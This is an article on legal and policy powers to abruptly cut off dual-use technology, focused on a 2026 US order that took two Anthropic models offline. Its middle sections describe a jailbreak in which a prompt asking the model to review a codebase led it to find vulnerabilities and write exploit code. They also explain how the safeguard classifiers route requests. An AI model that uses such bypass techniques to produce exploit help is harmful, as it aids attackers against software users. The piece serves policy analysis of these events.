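# Government powers to suddenly cut off civilian access to dangerous dual-use technology

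## What dual-use technology is and what a sudden cutoff involves

Dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also serve military, criminal or terrorist ends. Governments mostly restrict it through permanent licensing rules that change slowly. Occasionally a government imposes a cutoff, ending access that civilians already have, within hours, days or weeks. Past targets include radio, airspace and chemicals. The United States added artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2026, with an order that led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

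### One technology, two uses

Waterworks use chlorine to purify water, but it can also be used as a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against such weapons, lists it as a choking agent, one that fills the lungs with fluid, in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* Between October 2006 and July 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out suicide attacks without developing or producing any chemicals itself, by seizing lorries that were carrying chlorine for water purification and blowing them up, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS).

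Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of pen ink and a starting material for mustard agent, according to PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents*. Export controls on dual-use items also affect plenty of harmless trade. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the software in self-driving cars as an example.

Official definitions of dual-use technology differ slightly. The European Union's summary of its law, on EUR-Lex, covers items with both civil and military purposes. *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* also includes items with uses in terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use items and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the chemical weapons treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder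 keeps it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. Inspectors have time to check quantities, but an official trying to end a danger the same day usually can't check anybody's intentions, so a cutoff applies to the technology itself and affects everyone who uses it, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

### How a cutoff differs from licences, recalls and sanctions

Governments ordinarily control dual-use technology through licence requirements, which ban a transaction until the government permits it. BIS maintains a list of controlled commodities, software and technology, where "technology" means know-how such as blueprints and design plans. Exporters can check the list before they sign a contract.

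"Export" covers more than shipments abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of an American engineer who shares controlled infrared camera technology with a Chinese colleague, which the law may treat as a transfer in China. An oral briefing or a site visit can be enough, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. US citizens, including naturalised ones, and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule (BIS, *Deemed exports*).

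BIS can also act without publishing a rule, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a licence requirement now applies to it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they have usually concerned dealings with specific counterparties.

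Whether a measure is a cutoff depends on more than its legal form. A licence requirement is ordinary regulation when exporters can plan around it, but it becomes a cutoff when it takes effect overnight on a product already in wide use, because users lose access until the government grants a licence. The June 2026 order worked this way, although, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out, foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export.

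Sanctions on a named person shut out only that person and leave the product available to everyone else. A product recall deals with a defect and need not interrupt use. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company sent a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the case as an example of how regulators already handle software-driven vehicles.

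Grounding a defective aircraft is closer to a cutoff, since it also takes a product away from its users immediately. But a defective aircraft endangers the people aboard, who have good reason to want it fixed. A dual-use product works as its maker intended, and the danger comes from a minority of its users.

### The four steps

Every cutoff involves a finding of danger, an order, a point of control where the order takes effect, and a way for the cutoff to end. Perez divides safety stops more finely, into detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return. Perez's best-documented example is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after crashes of planes flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines.

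Regulators have to judge how much evidence is enough to justify a cutoff. After the second 737 MAX crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. All three acted before anyone had established the cause of the crash, and they took different amounts of time to decide despite responding to much the same events.

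Agencies in many fields can then order the cutoff without asking a court first, and judges review the order only afterwards. A careful order also covers operations already under way. The FAA, for example, let aircraft in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut down in sequence.

An order to cut off a technology works only through a point of control, meaning a company, device or gateway that can actually stop its use. Airliners are an easy case because a modest number of airlines fly them and regulators know who they are. Often there is no such point, or nobody has the authority to use it. Perez had two language models from different developers code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening,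 nothing stopped the system, though the percentage is rough because the database holds only reported incidents. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority, which an order could supply. An order would help less with vehicles and robots, because the means of stopping them was mostly missing.

A sudden cutoff can end in three ways. Regulators may restore access, as the FAA did in November 2020 when it let the 737 MAX fly again after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed first. The grounding order had set no end date, and the FAA lifted it on proof that the risk had gone. That standard is harder to meet for dual-use technology, because a manufacturer cannot fix a customer's intentions the way it can fix a faulty control system. Permanent rules may instead replace the emergency measure. According to Just Security,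 "is informed" letters often come before broader public restrictions. Finally, the order may lapse. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order directly when it has no time to sue, but the order can last no more than sixty days.

A court can cancel a cutoff order, but the cutoff may continue. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court issued an injunction against what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court held that the department was not in contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order.

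### Services, goods and information

Whether a point of control exists depends mostly on what kind of thing the technology is. A service, such as sending out a signal or answering queries, needs a provider to keep performing it, so a government can stop it by reaching the provider. With goods, an order to manufacturers and shops ends new sales, but officials must track down what customers already hold or persuade them to give it up. Published information is the hardest to cut off, because nobody knows how many copies exist or where they are, and no order can recall them. US export law allows for this. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, no licence is needed for research that uses publicly available information or for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

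Some products fall into more than one of these categories. A car is a good, but Tesla could change the behaviour of two million of its cars remotely because each one still received software from the company.

AI models also fall into both categories, and for them the difference matters a great deal. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. A developer can keep the weights private or publish them.

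A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet, through an app or through an interface that lets their own software send requests. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that because such a model is a service, a government can withdraw it by administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer. Companies' continuity plans had not allowed for this because they assumed that an outage would be caused by a failure on the provider's side.

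Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, which makes it published information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which hinders casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model can send a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install one.

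An order to the provider can fully cut off access to a hosted AI model only while the model's weights remain secret. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the provider and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

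Those safeguards also matter to the first step, because the finding of danger may concern a way around them. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class, such as a wide range of hacking skills. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it suspected no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant, and that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Anthropic was contesting an order against its own product, so it had a motive to stress this. But Bengio and colleagues, who had no such stake, similarly found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a fairly high rate. If that is right, the existence of a narrow jailbreak alone is weak evidence of unusual danger. One would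 want to know how much it unlocks, and whether other models already do the same things without a jailbreak.

### Four questions to ask of any cutoff

A radio ban and an AI shutdown have little in common on the surface, but four questions apply to both.

The speed of a cutoff is measured from the order to when use actually stops, so an order signed in an hour can still be slow to take effect if it has to reach thousands of shops.

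How much use a cutoff stops depends partly on whether the point of control covered all users. The rest depends on substitution, which means users moving to another product, supplier or method. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, suggests that American restrictions on hosted models may push other countries further towards open-weight ones. That forecast is plausible, but measuring substitution after the event is harder, because the people a government most wants to stop are also the least likely to report what they switched to.

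A sudden cutoff can harm lawful users immediately, as when a flight can't leave. It can also have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear a restriction, including people no order ever named. Some harm outlasts the order. Perez reports that after the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill was hurting the same coast at the time, so the moratorium did not cause all of that damage.

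It matters how a cutoff ended and why. The government may have restored access, written permanent rules or let the order expire. Proof that the danger had passed may have led to this, but so may a court ruling, a negotiated concession or an expiry date, none of which shows that the technology became safer.

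## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

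### The two models

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that do defensive cybersecurity work, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had shared the first Mythos model with a limited group in April, and warned that its ability to find software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) made it too risky to distribute widely. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

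Fable 5's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like dangerous hacking work. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still get help only with harmless tasks. It calls this a safety margin. Fable 5 had the widest margin Anthropic had ever used, and many users complained about it.

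The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic had worked with US officials, the British government's AI testing institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody objected.

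### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It's unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

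Accounts of Friday morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had raised such a threat with Anthropic before.

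The 90-minute deadline came in a phone call, hours before there was a written order, though many accounts treat it as part of the order. It would have run out at 2:30 pm, and neither model went offline then. The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately.

The best evidence of when access ended is a log kept by the blogger Simon Willison. He still had Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps at 9:01 pm Eastern. He also ran a script that sent the model a short greeting through the API about once a minute, which got a reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm. Fable 5 therefore stayed available for almost nine hours after the phone call, and for four hours and 38 minutes after the letter. Willison's log covers only one person's connection, but Axios also reported that access ended at about 10 pm.

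An order to one company that centrally controlled its product therefore took an evening to stop use. Technical work may explain little of that delay, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives were still arguing with the administration after they learned that export rules were coming.

### What the order covered

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It required Anthropic, immediately and "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or to any foreign person, wherever located (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic would have faced financial and civil penalties for a breach (Axios, *Trump admin blocks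 foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June identified the legal authority for the order as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far that Act reaches.

Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to Freifeld, who saw a copy. Anthropic complained the same evening that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a letter can name the users it is meant to stop without describing the bypass.

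That sentence did not bar Americans from using the models, but under the deemed export rule it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. A provider that had checked passports when customers signed up might have kept serving Americans. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, so the government had stated no complaint against most of the people who newly lost access.

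The order also affected Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them might keep out the researchers who could fix the problem. Users abroad had quickly come to rely on the models. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of talks, and a European Commission spokesman told AFP that the cutoff underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty (*Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order*, 2026).

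### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, the administration's former AI chief, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's account in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had broken through the safeguards separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he also said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

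Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this revealed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The company concluded that if withdrawing a widely used commercial product over such a finding became the general standard, no developer could release new models.

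Both sides agree that Amazon found a real bypass, that officials wanted the model off the market, and that Anthropic kept it available until the order came. They disagree about how much the bypass unlocked, and therefore about whether Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model was reckless or reasonable.

Unnamed officials gave reasons for the order that differed from Sacks's version and that a patch could not address. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. An official also said that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. If that was the real concern, the bypass prompted the order, but the underlying reason was the model's skill. According to Nolan,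 Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but that it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. Other critics suspected retaliation for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.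 More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The judgements of Moussouris and Stamos carry more weight than the number of signatures because both had looked at the research or an analysis of it.

Little comparable evidence is available from the government, whose case in the press rests on Sacks's posts and on anonymous officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order may have rested on better evidence than the public has seen, but fewer people than usual would have had a formal chance to challenge it.

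### Anthropic's tests and the new classifier

Anthropic published its fuller defence on 30 June, after testing whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model that Anthropic tested also managed the harder part, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's line of small, cheap models, as well as Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

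If the results are right, the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic was testing in its own defence, and its post doesn't say how many attempts each model needed. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers happened to extract. Someone more determined might have got further with the same technique, which is presumably what worried officials. An independent tester would most need to check Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin.

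Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, also omitted that Fable 5 had written exploit code. It described a bypass that identified minor flaws. The later tests suggest that the code was unremarkable, but an official who knew about it that day would have had some reason to think the company was taking the bypass too lightly.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, did test the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems at odds with the order, since the same department imposed the controls and its own testers thought well of the safeguards even before the fix. However, we have only Anthropic's account of their opinion.

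The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations on it. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms.

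A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests found could do both the vulnerability search and the exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the fix changed very little about what an attacker could obtain. Otherwise, the bypass was more dangerous than Anthropic thought, and the new classifier matters, but the 99 per cent figure doesn't show what a modified technique could do.

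### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day after the order. Amodei, whose relations with the administration were poor, took a hands-off role, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead, according to Wingrove and Metz. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June, when he wrote to Brown that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He cleared more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use the model without a licence. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list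 of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than the other model. The government could name its users and hold Anthropic to that list, whereas a product open to the public has to rely on its safeguards. The restriction had in effect shifted from nationality to a list of approved users. Semafor also reported that the US had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Approving organisations one by one deals with that worry in a way that a better classifier would not.

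On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, so some accounts confuse the end of the order with the return of the model. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for the rest of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

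In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW, the German broadcaster. Anthropic's own post lists further commitments:

- It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
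- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share its threat intelligence reports before it publishes them.
- It will set up dedicated teams and provide a significant amount of computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry, alongside a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

A patch would have answered the complaint about the bypass, but these terms also cover models that did not yet exist. Anthropic presents much of this as an expansion of the testing it had done with the government for nearly two years, and it may have been willing to offer it anyway. But Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters. Although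 the controls had ended, the department could still use the threat of them to enforce a nominally voluntary arrangement.

### Voluntary review and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to handle such cases by agreement. The order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would use that process to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

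The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Axios reported that Sacks had secured that limit because he feared licensing would let the biggest developers shape the rules in their favour.

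Neither the framework nor the definition of a covered model existed when Anthropic released Fable 5. The executive order also left agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law while the White House disclaimed any licensing of AI. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. After 12 June, developers had a strong reason to take part. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a de facto licensing regime.

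OpenAI's next release followed this pattern. On 26 June, the same day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and its flagship version, Sol. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that OpenAI was limiting the release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration had approved roughly 20 customers, according to O'Brien. OpenAI said that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested, and that it fell below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI complied because it saw this as the quickest way to a wider release, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps tools from defenders as well as everyone else. It released Sol publicly on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according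 to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI's limited preview delayed access to a new model by 13 days, whereas the Anthropic order took away one that people had already built into their work. By that measure, a staged release does much less damage. Its legal basis is also weaker, because OpenAI was complying with a request, and waiting customers had no order to challenge. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got new models, without any law or oversight.

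The public hasn't seen the framework that might have settled the rules. An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised it and would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the largest companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

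On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. On 13 October the review framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

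## The legal authorities for an immediate cutoff in the United States

No federal statute deals with switching off a dangerous AI model, so an administration that wants to do it has to use a power that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026 Lutnick used export law, which can bind a company within minutes and gives the courts little role. It is doubtful whether export law covers a model that answers questions over the internet, and no judge has ruled on it.

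### How an "is informed" letter works

The power to send an "is informed" letter comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and several provisions in part 744 of the EAR set out when BIS may use it. BIS based the letters that stopped chip sales to China on a risk of weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security. Lutnick used section 744.22, a newer provision on military intelligence that BIS added in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

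*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets BIS send such a letter if it only finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in one of the listed countries and tells the company which exports now need a licence. The bureau does not have to show evidence, name a suspected user or set an end date. The reason Lutnick gave in June only repeated the regulation's wording.

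BIS also needs less agreement within the government to forbid an export this way than to permit one, since the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve these letters. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that CAISI does the department's risk assessments, S&P Global reported.

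The letter stays in force until BIS revises or withdraws it by another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). BIS can easily revise it, as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic showed.

In the meantime the company can apply for a licence through an online portal, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with "a presumption of denial". Applicants must also supply everything they know about the military-intelligence end use, so a company that knows of none has little to submit. Individual licences were not a realistic way to restore access to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advises other companies to consider doing the same.

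A company that ignores the letter risks prosecution. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar the company from exporting controlled items and impose a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 (since raised for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Nobody has settled whether a violation would mean one customer, one session or one reply, but under any of these definitions, a service as large as Anthropic's could incur ruinous fines in an evening.

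Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual requirements that agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments, and the usual right to judicial review. BIS still cannot impose a civil fine without a formal hearing, so a company that wants a hearing about a letter would apparently have to disobey it first. The president must also give two congressional committees advance notice of amendments to the regulations, but this does not apply to a letter to one company, because the letter does not amend them.

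Courts can still hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but claims based on the statute are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged BIS's decision to put it on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the decision because the company was unlikely to show that BIS had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the Act. A judge could therefore find Lutnick's reading of the law strained and still leave his letter in force.

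### The two legal bases in the June letter

Lutnick cited section 744.22 and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). The first problem with section 744.22 is that it concerns military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this mismatch odd. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

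The government has a reasonable answer to this. The regulation is about diversion, and diverted goods often travel through third countries. A Chinese officer could open an account from almost anywhere, so the regulation could at least be read to allow a worldwide licence requirement for one product. A bigger problem for the government is that BIS may require a licence only for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", and every use of a model by every foreigner is hard to describe as specific.

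The regulation also defines its targets narrowly. A "military-intelligence end use" means work on weapons and other listed military items in support of military intelligence, so helping a foreign spy break into a bank probably wouldn't qualify. The government has broader authority if it relies on who the user is, since the regulation also seems to cover items meant for a "military-intelligence end user", whatever the purpose. That category includes Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, but not civilian spy agencies or ordinary criminals. Officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but nobody has said publicly whether the group was military.

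The letter was on firm ground in one respect, because section 744.22 can apply to a model that is not on BIS's control list. The provision covers any item subject to the EAR, which includes almost everything located in the United States. Published software is exempt, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed this exemption because so many people were using Fable 5. That claim looks weak, because BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) treats software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and nobody could download Fable 5.

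Section 4817(b)(1) lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it has no military-intelligence test. It expressly allows interim controls, such as telling one company that it needs a licence. But it applies only to technology that has already been identified through the process in the preceding subsection. The president leads that process, with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments taking part. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how well controls would work, and they must include a period for public comment.

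Commerce has published nothing showing that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 went through this process, and there had been no time for it three days after their release. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, posted on Rep. Liccardo's office website, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked on what basis he claimed authority to bypass it. Kessler's defence that "is informed" letters need no interagency review may well be right for section 744.22, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4817, which depends on an interagency process.

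The government might reply that it had identified AI as a whole earlier, in November 2018, when BIS invited public comment on fourteen categories of possible emerging technology, including AI. However, that notice only asked questions about a very broad field. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

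Lutnick's letter seems to combine the speed of the military-intelligence rule with the breadth of the emerging-technology statute, but the conditions attached to both are in doubt.

Section 744.22 also leaves open how dangerous an item has to be. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and because it has a sensitive ability at all. Anthropic's defence assumed that only added danger counts. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second, broader test, because no government can take a capability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The broader test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, which is partly why he expects agencies to drift towards it. Nearly every frontier model would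 be a candidate for a letter under that test.

### What a hosted model sends its users

Both legal bases assume that something has been exported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick stretched laws on technology transfers to cover "mere usage". The definition of an export in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers items sent out of the country and deemed exports, which depend on a release. Under BIS's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either in speech or writing. The legal question is therefore what a user abroad receives after typing a prompt.

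Export law fits a model's weights best. A foreign employee who can open the weights file probably receives controlled technology, as both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay conclude, and a company that copies the weights to a data centre abroad exports an item. Customers never receive the weights, which stay on the provider's servers, so an order confined to the weights would have shut out some of Anthropic's own staff and left almost every customer online.

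**Outputs.** A reply reaches the user, and a written exchange can be a release. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein suggests that a reply explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might qualify. Most replies contain no such information, and the EAR don't control information that falls outside the definition or has already been published. That would exempt a marketing email, and perhaps also the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic said were already known.

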